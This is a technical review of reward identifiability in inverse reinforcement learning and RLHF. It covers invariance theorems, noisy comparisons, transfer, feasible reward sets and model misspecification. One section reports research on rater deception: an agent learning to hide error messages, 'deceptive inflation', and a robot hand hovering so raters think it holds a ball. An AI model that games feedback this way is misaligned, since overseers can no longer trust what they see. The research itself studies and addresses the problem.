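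The result for noisy policies holds because their action probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values within each state. In the two-state example, a Boltzmann-rational agent with α = 1 leaves A with probability 0.69. The log-odds, ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.8, equal the Q-value of leaving minus that of staying. An observer who knows α can recover every such difference, but not the overall level of the Q-values in a state. Potential shaping changes only this level, because it lowers every Q-value in s by Φ(s). The same holds for entropy-maximising policies, with soft Q-values in place of ordinary ones.

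Part of this was already known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and later Cao and colleagues (2021), with the result for entropy-maximising agents whose rewards depend only on the state and action. Skalse and colleagues added Boltzmann-rational agents, rewards that depend on the next state, comparisons between trajectories, and the ordering that connects them.

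The theorem about optimal policies assumes that the agent takes every optimal action with some positive probability, so an observer can conclude that any action it never takes is worse. This assumption rules out some of the odd explanations for an agent that leaves A and settles in B. For example, if the reward were 0 for staying in B and −1 for staying in A, the agent would lose no reward by briefly leaving B, so it would sometimes leave. Rewards of 1 for staying in A and 200 for staying in B are still consistent with the agent's behavior.

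Two rewards can share an optimal policy but rank imperfect policies differently, which can change the result of training that stops short of the optimum. The 2023 paper left open which rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse later proved that two rewards do so exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. Data from noisy policies therefore determines the whole ranking, while data from optimal policies is guaranteed to do so only in an environment with one state and two actions.

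Two sources can also complement each other. S′-redistribution leaves Q-functions unchanged but can alter the returns of complete trajectories, while zero-start shaping does the reverse. An observer who knows both the Q-function and the returns can work out the reward of every move that the agent could encounter. Any remaining ambiguity would have to come from shaping terms that average zero after every action. This requires Φ(s) = γE[Φ(s′)] in every state, which forces Φ to be zero because γ is below 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity when neither is at least as informative as the other. They add that most sources have similar gaps when the environment is fixed, and that data from several environments look more promising.

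### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones

A judge who makes mistakes can be more informative than one who never does, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how close the options are. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, with returns as the scores, and compares a single move with an empty fragment, which has a return of zero. If the judge picks the move 73% of the time, the move's reward is 1, and if the judge picks it 88% of the time, the reward is 2. A noiseless judge would pick the move every time in both cases. Noisy comparisons of fragments therefore determine the reward of every possible move, while noiseless ones generally determine only the order of the fragments by return.

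Occasionally, a judge's ordering also determines the ratios between rewards. Skalse and colleagues describe an environment with one state and two actions, worth 1 and 1 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, taking the better action once earns 1.9, the same as taking the worse action twice (1 + 0.9). If the judge ranks these as equal, that tie determines the ratio between the two rewards. In their other example, only one move has a nonzero reward, and any positive value for that reward fits the judge's choices equally well.

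A ranking of outcomes does not determine which lotteries over them are better. If three outcomes are worth 10, 4 and 0, an even lottery between the best and the worst averages 5 and beats the middle one. If the middle outcome is worth 6 instead, the ranking is the same but the middle outcome beats the lottery. Choices between lotteries can therefore distinguish rewards that rank outcomes identically. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that these choices determine a utility function up to its scale and offset. Theorem 3.12 gives the corresponding result for rewards, which the choices determine up to potential shaping and positive scaling.

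The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on knowing the exact form of the noise. If a judge picks the worse option 10% of the time however large the gap is, the comparisons reveal only the order. Normally distributed noise carries information about the gaps, but an observer who assumes the Bradley-Terry model will misread it. Suppose three options are spaced so that neighbours are one standard deviation of the noise apart. The judge prefers each option to the next one down 84% of the time, and the best to the worst 97.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply gaps of 1.67 between neighbours and 3.76 between the best and the worst, but the two smaller gaps sum to only 3.34. Even an observer who knows the right form can't recover the scale of the reward without knowing how noisy the judge is.

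In language-model training, people normally compare only answers to the same prompt. These comparisons leave a separate unknown constant in the reward for each prompt, which doesn't affect which answer to that prompt is best.

### What happens when the environment changes

All the results in the table assume that the learned reward is used only in the environment that produced the data. This is a serious restriction because, according to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), the main strength of reward learning is the promise of a reward that transfers to new settings.

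In the earlier example, where an action leads to two states with equal probability, the data cannot distinguish rewards of 1 and 1 from rewards of 11 and −9, because both pairs average 1. If the probabilities change to 90% and 10%, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 9 = 9. If the true rewards are 1 and 1, an agent that has learned the second pair will greatly overrate the action.

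Theorem 4.2 generalises this example. Whatever number is chosen for each state-action pair whose transition probabilities have changed, some reward in the original invariance class has those numbers as its averages in the new environment. The proof needs only two equations. If x and y are the rewards for the two outcomes, the data require 0.5x + 0.5y = 1, and an average of L in the new environment requires 0.9x + 0.1y = L. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so a solution exists for every L.

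This is true even if the change is tiny. If the odds shift from 50/50 to 51/49, rewards of 401 and −399 raise the average from 1 to 9. The smaller the change, the more extreme the rewards have to be, so limiting their size would help. If no reward could be above 12 or below −10, the new average would stay between 0.78 and 1.22. Theorem 4.2 shows that the data don't rule out the extreme rewards, not that an algorithm will choose them. Transfer therefore depends on the algorithm's biases, such as a bias towards small or simple rewards.

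Skalse strengthens the result by measuring the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. For all three standard behavioural models, after any change in the dynamics, the compatible rewards include pairs whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1. The same holds for a change in the discount factor, provided the agent's actions affect where it goes.

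The discount result follows from potential shaping, which cancels out only at the discount factor used to construct it. If the potential in the two-state example is 0 in A and −10 in B, shaping at γ = 0.9 gives rewards of −9 for moving to B, 3 for staying there, 1 for staying in A and 10 for moving back. At that discount factor, moving to B and staying there is worth 18 under both the original and shaped rewards, and staying in A is worth 10. At γ = 0.8, staying in A is worth 5 under both rewards. Moving to B and staying there is worth 8 under the original reward but only 3 under the shaped reward, so an agent trained on the shaped reward stays in A.

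The result about changed dynamics requires the reward to depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the gamble has a single reward, 1, whatever the odds, and S′-redistribution disappears. Many papers assume this, but a person who bets on a race cares about the outcome, and a fixed reward for placing the bet cannot represent that once the odds change.

Nor does the assumption guarantee transfer. Skalse points out that an averaged form of shaping survives, which adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward, with the average taken under the old dynamics. Under the new dynamics this no longer cancels out, and the leftover is

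γ · ( E_old[Φ(s′)] − E_new[Φ(s′)] )

A large enough potential can make this term outweigh the true reward. The ambiguity is smaller than before, because there is one free number per state instead of one per state and action. If the reward depends on the state alone, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives a condition on the dynamics under which an observer can recover it up to a constant. Another remedy is to collect data under different dynamics. An observer who learned that the gamble averages 1 at both 50/50 and 90/10 odds could work out that both rewards are 1.

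### When raters see only part of what happened

In the table, judges see the whole of each trajectory they compare. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a NeurIPS paper from Amsterdam and Berkeley, drops this assumption. In its model, judges see only some observations, such as a log file, and form a belief about what the AI system did. They then compare the expected returns under that belief, with Bradley-Terry noise.

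Let G be the list of true returns, one for each possible sequence of states, and let B be a matrix whose rows give the probabilities that the rater assigns to the sequences after each observation. The rater's choices depend on G only through the product BG, so adding a change G′ to G leaves every comparison the same if BG′ = 0. G′ must also be a possible return function, meaning a discounted sum of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of changes that meet both conditions the ambiguity, and they prove that the feedback determines the return function up to a constant and a member of this set.

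This ambiguity is more dangerous than potential shaping, which moves all returns from a given starting state by the same amount and so never affects which policy is best. The changes that Lang and colleagues describe can move those returns by different amounts, which can make a different policy optimal.

In one example, an AI agent installs graphics software and can add a command that hides error messages. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without that command, so the rater's choices depend only on the average reward across the two cases, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Suppose the rater sees a successful log and believes there is a 10% chance that the agent used the command. If the reward for success is 10 without the command and 8 with it, the average is 9.8. Rewards of 0 without the command and 98 with it have the same average, so they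 fit the feedback equally well, but an agent trained on them would learn to hide errors. This can happen even if the learning system knows the rater's beliefs exactly.

In another example, the agent installs a Python package, and the default log is empty when the installation succeeds. The rater cannot tell a silent success from a skipped installation, but the feedback still leaves no ambiguity about the returns. The only change in returns that would leave the feedback the same cannot be written as a sum of rewards for individual states, so no reward function produces it.

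Standard RLHF treats the rater's choices as if they reflected everything that happened, so it rewards the agent for looking good. Lang and colleagues write J_obs for how good a policy looks to the rater on average, and J for how good it is. The difference between them is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Suppose one policy looks best to the rater but isn't, and another is best but doesn't look it. The first looks better and is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. If observations are deterministic, RLHF has then either increased the rater's overestimates, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or reduced the rater's underestimates while lowering true value, which they call overjustification. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. They compare overjustification to a student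 who uses an hour-long meeting with an adviser to describe last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that accounts for the rater's beliefs, using simulated raters in four variants of the two installation examples. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal action in all four. The new version chose the best action in three, but in one of these the theory predicted remaining ambiguity, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

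The harder problem is finding out what raters believe. Because nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer system, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of features, the higher-level properties that people care about. The true return is a weighted sum of the features that are present, and the rater's score is a sum, with the same weights, of the features the rater believes are present. In a well-known early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand hovered between the camera and a ball, and raters thought it was holding the ball. If the designers know that a rater believed this, they can attribute the high score to grasping rather than hovering.

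Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs are varied enough. This holds when the actual features of every possible trajectory are a linear combination of the features the rater believes are present after various observations. The beliefs can be wrong, as long as the designers know what they are. Designers who don't know the beliefs can use a different model of the rater, provided it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

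### Finite environments, unlimited data and the right model

Skalse and colleagues prove their theorems for environments with finitely many states and actions, which is probably the least important restriction. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for entropy-maximising agents to much more general spaces, including continuous ones. The reward is again identifiable up to potential shaping, apart from changes on events with probability zero.

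The assumption of unlimited data matters more, especially for noisy comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge prefers the better option 99.9% of the time if its reward is 6.9 higher, and 99.99% of the time if its reward is 9.2 higher. To tell these two gaps apart, an observer has to distinguish a judge who errs once in 1,000 comparisons from one who errs once in 10,000. The theorems describe what a source could reveal with unlimited data, not how many comparisons or demonstrations an algorithm would need.

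These results also assume that the behavioural model is correct. If it is wrong, an observer can infer an invariance class that does not contain the true reward, even with unlimited data.

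## Did learning theorists take up the identifiability results?

Learning theorists who study IRL took most of their identifiability results from sources other than AI alignment research. Control theorists and economists had worked on the ambiguity of rewards for decades, and three mathematicians published a central theorem two years before Skalse and colleagues. A group in Milan had also begun to estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with observed behavior. Learning theorists took up the invariance theorems late, and one of the recent theory papers discussed below argues with them in detail.

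### Results from outside alignment research

Cao and colleagues trace the problem back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone who watches an optimal controller can recover its cost function. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s, when they tried to infer utility functions from choices. One of their motives, to predict what people will do in a new environment, was close to that of the alignment researchers. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so a model fitted to their old behaviour stops working. Predicting their new behaviour requires knowing the rewards they face.

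Magnac and Thesmar had a version of the theorem for entropy-maximising agents by 2002. They worked on dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that models people who look ahead as they choose repeatedly among a few options. In machine learning, Amin and Singh showed that experiments in many environments can reveal an optimal agent's state-only reward up to its scale and offset. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are typically enough if the agent maximises entropy, and that the scale can then be recovered too, because how randomly the agent acts depends on how strong its preferences are.

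### Recovering a reward from two discount factors

The derivation starts from a property of the entropy-maximising policy. If V(s) is the soft value of a state, meaning the expected return plus entropy bonuses from there on, then α log π(a|s) = Qsoft(s, a) − V(s). The soft Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so rearranging gives

R(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

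The observer knows the policy but not V. According to Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, every choice of V gives exactly one reward, and that reward produces the observed policy. They prove this by comparing the chosen V with the actual soft value of the resulting reward. The equations imply that the largest difference between the two is at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. By the same reasoning, the smallest difference cannot be negative, so the two values are equal.

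Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. Because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. Setting V to zero everywhere gives R = α log π, a reward that only restates the policy, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly make this choice and so treat the demonstrator as short-sighted.

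Now suppose the observer also sees a policy π̃ for the same reward under a different discount factor or different transitions. The formula holds again with a new soft value Ṽ, and since the reward is the same, the two right-hand sides must be equal:

α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)] = α log π̃(a|s) + Ṽ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[Ṽ(s′)]

There is one such equation for every state and action, all of them linear, and there are 2n unknowns. In the two-state example with α = 1, the observer might see the agent at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5:

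| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying in A | 0.413 | 0.605 |
| Probability of staying in B | 0.966 | 0.929 |

Let D be the amount by which V is higher in B than in A at γ = 0.9, and D̃ the same amount at γ = 0.5. In state A, the log-odds of leaving are 0.35 at the higher discount factor and −0.43 at the lower one. The immediate rewards have not changed, so the difference must come from the future:

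0.9D − 0.5D̃ = 0.78

The formula also says how much more the agent gets for staying in B than for staying in A. At γ = 0.9 the answer is log(0.966/0.413) + 0.1D, and at γ = 0.5 it is log(0.929/0.605) + 0.5D̃. Setting these equal gives

0.5D̃ − 0.1D = 0.42

Adding the two equations gives 0.8D = 1.2, so D = 1.5. Staying in B is therefore worth 0.85 + 0.15 = 1 more than staying in A. The log-odds in each state give the remaining gaps: switching is worth 1 less than staying in A and 2 less than staying in B. These gaps match the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, which behaviour can determine only up to a constant.

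The method fails if the agent's actions don't affect the next state. The agent then chooses by immediate reward alone, whatever the discount factor, and the observer never learns how one state compares with another. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if the equations leave only a constant undetermined, which means the system has rank 2n − 1. Rolland and colleagues used a rank test of this kind in 2022 for demonstrations from several experts.

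A pair of environments that passes the test may still be useless in practice if the two are nearly the same. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an error of 0.01 in the figure 0.42 changes D by about 0.01. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error in the corresponding figure changes D by 0.89.

Kuno Kim and colleagues (2021) found that a single environment can be enough if the task ends at a known time and the reward does not change. On the last step, the agent considers only immediate rewards. On the step before that, it also considers where it will end up. Comparing its choices on the two steps separates present from future reward, much as changing the discount factor does. Their result covered deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random transitions. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in A needs only two steps. But if an agent has to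 alternate between two groups of states, the reward stays ambiguous however long the task lasts, because one can add c to every reward in the first group and subtract c/γ from every reward in the second without changing any of the agent's choices.

These results are more useful for artificial agents than for people. An observer can rarely change how much a person values the future, so actions would need to have different consequences in the second environment. The person would also have to want the same things in both environments, and the observer would have to know α.

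### Estimating every compatible reward

In 2021, Metelli and colleagues in Milan proposed estimating the whole feasible reward set from data instead of narrowing it down to one reward, which could be chosen later. Lindner and colleagues (2022) extended this to tasks with a fixed number of steps. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) then proved how much data the problem requires in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

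They describe the set with a formula from the two earlier papers. In the discounted notation used so far, a reward is feasible if there are state values V for which

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is zero for actions the expert takes and zero or more for all others. In the two-state example, with the reward for switching fixed at zero, this gives V(B) = 10b and V(A) = 9b, and the conditions on A become a ≤ 0.9b and b ≥ 0, as before.

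The formula is almost the same as the optimality-preserving transformation of Skalse and colleagues, with V in place of Ψ. The only difference is that Skalse and colleagues assume the expert uses every optimal action, so they require A to be strictly positive for actions the expert avoids. Both papers appeared at ICML 2023. In their introduction, Metelli and colleagues take the ambiguity from Ng and Russell and the feasible set from their own earlier work. Skalse and colleagues described nearly the same set to find out which later uses of a reward the ambiguity would spoil, while Metelli and colleagues wanted to know how much data it takes to estimate the set. Papers published at the same time can hardly build on each other, so missing citations at this date would be weak evidence of indifference.

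Metelli and colleagues judge an estimated set by its Hausdorff distance from the true set, which is the largest gap between a reward in either set and the closest reward in the other. Suppose that rewards in the two-state example lie between −1 and 1, and that the observer wrongly believes an attempt to leave A fails 56% of the time. The observer would then put the boundary at a ≤ 0.8b. The reward with a = 0.9 and b = 1 belongs to the true set, but the closest reward in the estimated set has a = 0.8, so the distance is 0.1. An algorithm that returned only one feasible reward would do badly by this measure, because most of the true set would be far from it.

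Their main theorem concerns an algorithm that must come within ε of the true set with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, any such algorithm needs a number of samples of at least the order of

(H³SA / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and H is the number of steps. This holds even if the learner can query the environment and the expert in any state it likes. Sampling all states and actions equally often achieves the bound, apart from logarithmic factors. For 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 26 million, before a constant factor that the theorem does not specify.

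The final S in the formula comes from estimating the transitions. The feasible set contains rewards that give later states almost any values, so the learner must estimate the whole distribution of next states for every action in every state. The number of samples needed for each estimate grows with the number of states, S, so the total number of samples grows roughly with the square of S.

Metelli and colleagues also found that requiring the reward to depend on the state alone, a popular way of reducing the ambiguity, makes estimation harder. Small errors in the estimated transitions can then cause large errors in the feasible set, which doesn't happen if the reward can also depend on the action. Suppose an expert picks an action that leads to state G 51% of the time and to state H otherwise, over an action that leads to each state half the time. The expert must like G at least as much as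 H, but an observer who estimates the 51% as 49% would conclude the opposite. If the true rewards are 1 for G and −1 for H, the closest rewards in the estimated set are 0 and 0, a distance of 1. Reducing the estimation error doesn't shrink this distance while the estimate remains below 50%. If the reward could depend on the action, a small bonus for the chosen action would compensate for the error.

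### Why the feasible set fails in large environments

If the amount of data needed grows with the square of the number of states, the method is impractical for most real problems, such as learning from drivers or helicopter pilots. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that a small number of known features determine rewards and transitions. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, proved that the feasible set still cannot be learned efficiently under this assumption.

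Their proof uses a task with one step, many possible starting states and two actions. The first action earns θ in every state and the second earns nothing, so θ is the only number to learn. If the expert takes the first action in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1, but if the expert takes the second action in even one state, both actions must be equally good and θ must be 0. A learner that skips even one state cannot tell these cases apart, so with a million states it needs a million observations of the expert to estimate θ.

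Lazzati and colleagues avoid this by replacing the yes-or-no question of feasibility with a score. A reward's score is the expert's regret under it, so zero means the reward fits perfectly. If all million states are equally likely, the expert who deviates in one of them has a regret of only θ/1,000,000, and the learner can safely ignore the difference. The number of samples needed to estimate the transitions then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Their algorithm classifies one candidate reward at a time as compatible or not, so it never has to list an infinite set.

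In their example, an expert who could have a muffin, a cake or a soup picks the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another gives 1 to the cake and 0 to the other two. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so the feasible set excludes both. But choosing the muffin has a regret of 0.01 under the first reward and 1 under the second, so the second is a much worse explanation of the expert's choice.

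A weakness of the score is that it depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing the second candidate by 100 gives the cake 0.01 and everything else 0, which reduces the regret to 0.01 even though the reward still describes the same tastes. A reward of zero everywhere still gets a perfect score. The measure makes a candidate easy to test, but excluding the degenerate rewards that Ng and Russell described requires another rule.

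*Reward Compatibility* lists ways to reduce ambiguity in its introduction and cites Skalse and colleagues as an example of one, gathering additional human feedback. The citation is background and describes their paper loosely, since the paper mainly proves how much ambiguity each kind of feedback leaves.

### Replacing equivalence with a worst-case loss

The closest contact between the two literatures is *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Lazzati and Metelli. They observe that most algorithms pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. The usual remedy is to collect data or add assumptions until the set contains almost no rewards besides the true one. Skalse and colleagues require only that all the remaining rewards give the same result in the intended use, which Lazzati and Metelli call a "more powerful and general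 approach".

They make two criticisms of it. The first is that, except for simple kinds of feedback and simple uses, it is hard to check whether all the remaining rewards give the same result. The second is that the answer is only yes or no, so a single reward that leads to a slightly different policy is enough for a no, even if the difference hardly matters.

Lazzati and Metelli therefore attach a loss to each use of a reward. If the aim is to act well, the loss is the regret of the chosen policy. Since the true reward could be anywhere in the feasible set, they choose the policy x that minimises the largest possible loss:

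min over x of ( max over feasible r of Loss(r, x) )

The designer can use this expression to measure how bad things could get. If its value is too high, the available feedback is not informative enough for the intended use.

They illustrate the difference with a one-step task that has three actions and two feasible rewards. The first reward gives 1 to action a₁ and nothing to the others. The second gives 1 − Δ to a₁, 1 to a₂ and nothing to a₃. The best action is a₁ under the first reward and a₂ under the second, so the test of Skalse and colleagues fails for every positive Δ, however small. With Δ = 0.1, the losses are:

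| Policy | Loss under first reward | Loss under second reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a₁ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always a₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a₁ and a₂ with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| a₁ with probability 0.91, otherwise a₂ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Always taking a₁ loses at most 0.1, so the ambiguity does little harm. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss makes the two possible losses equal. If p is the probability of a₁, this requires 1 − p = pΔ, so p = 1/(1 + Δ) and the worst-case loss is Δ/(1 + Δ). Lazzati and Metelli recommend the equal mixture and give the worst-case loss as Δ. Both are slips, since the equal mixture can lose 0.5, but their point about small differences still holds.

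They also provide an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the lowest and highest answers that any feasible reward allows and reports the midpoint. In a small simulation, Alice values balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and her true preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. The algorithm gets six pieces of feedback, with at least one demonstration or comparison of each kind, all consistent with her values. The feasible answers run from −0.62 to 1.02, so it reports 0.2, with a possible error of 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes negative numbers, so the six pieces of feedback did not even settle which policy Alice prefers, and only further feedback can reduce this uncertainty.

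The criticism that the invariance framework is qualitative is fair for the 2023 paper, although Skalse's later work measures distances between rewards. The difficulty of checking equivalence is a weaker objection for the standard kinds of data, because the invariance theorems already establish which rewards are equivalent. The theorems also show when a worst-case approach offers little. After a change in the dynamics, compatible rewards can disagree without limit, so the worst-case loss would also be unlimited if rewards could take any value. Lazzati and Metelli restrict rewards to between 0 and 1, and in such cases the size of the guarantee depends heavily on that restriction.

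### What the newest theory papers use

Recent papers on the statistics of IRL more often start from Cao and colleagues. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues estimate the expert's policy from data and then insert it into the formula R = α log π + V − γE[V]. The formula leaves V free, so they choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square along the expert's path.

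For a person who makes a single repeated choice with α = 1 and takes coffee over tea 73% of the time, this rule gives coffee a reward of 0.27 and tea −0.73. The data determine the gap of 1 between the two rewards, and the rule sets their level. In larger environments the rule also determines how much of a state's value comes from immediate reward, which matters if someone later uses the reward elsewhere. Belomestny and colleagues acknowledge that they are selecting a representative reward without removing the ambiguity. They prove how quickly the estimate approaches that representative as data accumulate. Their literature review describes the work of Skalse and colleagues in one sentence, as a comparison between the ambiguity of different expert models, and their proofs do not rely on it.

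*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also draws on Cao and colleagues for identifiability and does not cite Skalse and colleagues. It studies how quickly an imitator's behaviour approaches the best imitation that its class of rewards allows, measured by the KL divergence between trajectories. Earlier IRL bounds shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations, while this one shrinks in inverse proportion to the number itself, so a hundred times as many demonstrations cut the bound on the error by a factor of about 100 instead of 10. The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that it is identifiable, meaning that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour. When identifiability fails, the analysis can treat weights that produce the same behaviour as one.

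Use of the feasible set has also continued to spread. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) use it to combine several imperfect demonstrators. A reward is feasible if, under it, each demonstrator's regret stays within a limit declared for that demonstrator. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and the paper gives a condition that guarantees the set will shrink.

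Suppose earlier demonstrators between them used 20 combinations of state and action, and a newcomer spends 40% of the time on other combinations. Rewards are scaled to add up to 1. If each familiar combination gets a reward of 1/20, the earlier demonstrators lose nothing, but the newcomer loses 0.4/20 = 0.02. If the newcomer's declared limit on this loss is below 0.02, the method rules out this reward. Kim and colleagues also prove that if the demonstrators vary enough, the method can recover rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if nobody demonstrated a policy close to it.

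The table sorts these papers by the four degrees of reception. They are a sample, and other papers may use the invariance theorems more.

| Degree of reception | Invariance theorems of Skalse and colleagues | Theorems of Cao and colleagues | Feasible reward set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Main venue | ICML 2023 | NeurIPS 2021 | ICML 2021 and 2023 |
| 2. Background citation | Lazzati and colleagues; Belomestny and colleagues | Lazzati and Metelli; Lazzati and colleagues | Belomestny and colleagues |
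| 3. Part of a technical argument | Lazzati and Metelli | Belomestny and colleagues; *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | |
| 4. Changed the question | None of these papers | None of these papers | Lazzati and Metelli; Lazzati and colleagues; Kim and colleagues |

A paper can be in the third row without agreeing with the earlier work. Lazzati and Metelli devote a section of their appendix to the framework of Skalse and colleagues, restate its condition formally, and derive a more general one to replace it. They keep the framework's central idea that ambiguity about the reward matters only relative to how the reward will be used. The statistical papers had less need of the invariance theorems because they assume a single behavioural model, for which Cao and colleagues give a formula.

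Lazzati and Metelli, Belomestny and colleagues, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* do not cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which they did not need because all three assume a behavioural model. The theorem bears most directly on the method of Kim and colleagues, which needs no model of how demonstrators make mistakes but requires a limit on how much reward those mistakes lose. No one can infer that limit from observing the demonstrators, so it has to come from someone who already knows roughly how competent they are.

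## How much harm does a slightly wrong model of the human do?

The identifiability theorems assume a correct behavioural model, but human data differ detectably from data generated by the standard models. Skalse and Abate wrote two conference papers, the first posted in 2022, and a long 2026 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* on whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward.

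### What it means to tolerate an error

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who assumes behavioural model f when the person's behaviour actually comes from model g. If the true reward is R, the observer sees the policy g(R) and looks for a reward R′ such that f(R′) is that policy. The model f is robust to g if every such R′ is equivalent to R, whatever the true reward is. "Equivalent" can mean that the two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.

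The definition has three further conditions. The model f must lead to an equivalent reward when it is correct. It must be able to produce every policy that g can, so that the observer never sees behaviour that f rules out. Finally, f and g must differ, since otherwise there is no error to tolerate.

Skalse and Abate prove that f tolerates g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that maps every reward to an equivalent one. If g has this form, an observer who sees f(t(R)) infers t(R) or a reward equivalent to it, which is also equivalent to R. Conversely, if f tolerates g, one can define t(R) as the reward that the observer infers from g(R). One can therefore find every error that f tolerates by applying f to t(R) for every such t.

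### What the standard models tolerate

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Wrong temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong entropy weight only |

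Under the optimality model, the observer assumes that the actions a person takes are exactly the optimal ones. If the person's behaviour follows any other rule, then for at least one reward the observer will infer the wrong set of optimal actions.

An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can recover the best policy as long as the person's most common action in each state is the best one. Suppose a person in the two-state example takes the best action 90% of the time in both states, however much is at stake. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with α = 1 takes the log-odds, ln 9 ≈ 2.2, to be the gap in Q-values in each state. The true gaps are 0.8 in A and 3.8 in B. If switching earns nothing and staying earns a in A and b in B, the gaps are 0.9b − a and 1.9b, so the observer infers a = −1.16 and b = 1.16 instead of 1 and 2. The best policy is still to leave A and stay in B,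 but the ranking of other policies has changed. Staying in A forever is worth 10 and moving back and forth forever is worth 0, but the observer infers values of −11.6 and 0.

A wrong temperature does less damage. If the person's α is 0.5 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred rewards are 2 and 4, twice the true ones, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Skalse explains why noisy models tend to tolerate this kind of error. Shrinking a reward towards zero changes only its scale, so a continuous model that ignored scale would have to predict the same behaviour for every reward. The predictions of a usable continuous model must therefore depend on scale, and an observer who misjudges the noise level may get only the scale of the reward wrong.

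The maximum causal entropy model lies between the other two. Its agents also don't fit the Boltzmann row of the table, because they sometimes prefer a suboptimal action. At α = 5, leaving A is optimal, but an entropy-maximising agent leaves with probability 0.48. An observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that it should stay.

### A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even if the observer only needs the optimal policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains why with a three-state environment in which an agent can reach its destination directly or through an intermediate state.

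Suppose a traveller earns 5 by taking the direct route and nothing on either leg of the detour. The traveller's discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. From the traveller's noisy choices, the observer correctly infers that the direct route is better by 5. One reward function that fits this inference gives 5 for the direct route, −890 for the first leg of the detour and 1,000 for the second, because −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0. At the traveller's real discount factor, the detour would be worth −890 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 10, so a helper that planned with these rewards and the real discount factor would choose the detour.

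Potential shaping causes this problem, as it does when the environment changes, and limiting the size of rewards would again help. If every reward were between −100 and 100, the value of the second leg could differ by at most 1 between the two discount factors, which is too little to outweigh 5.

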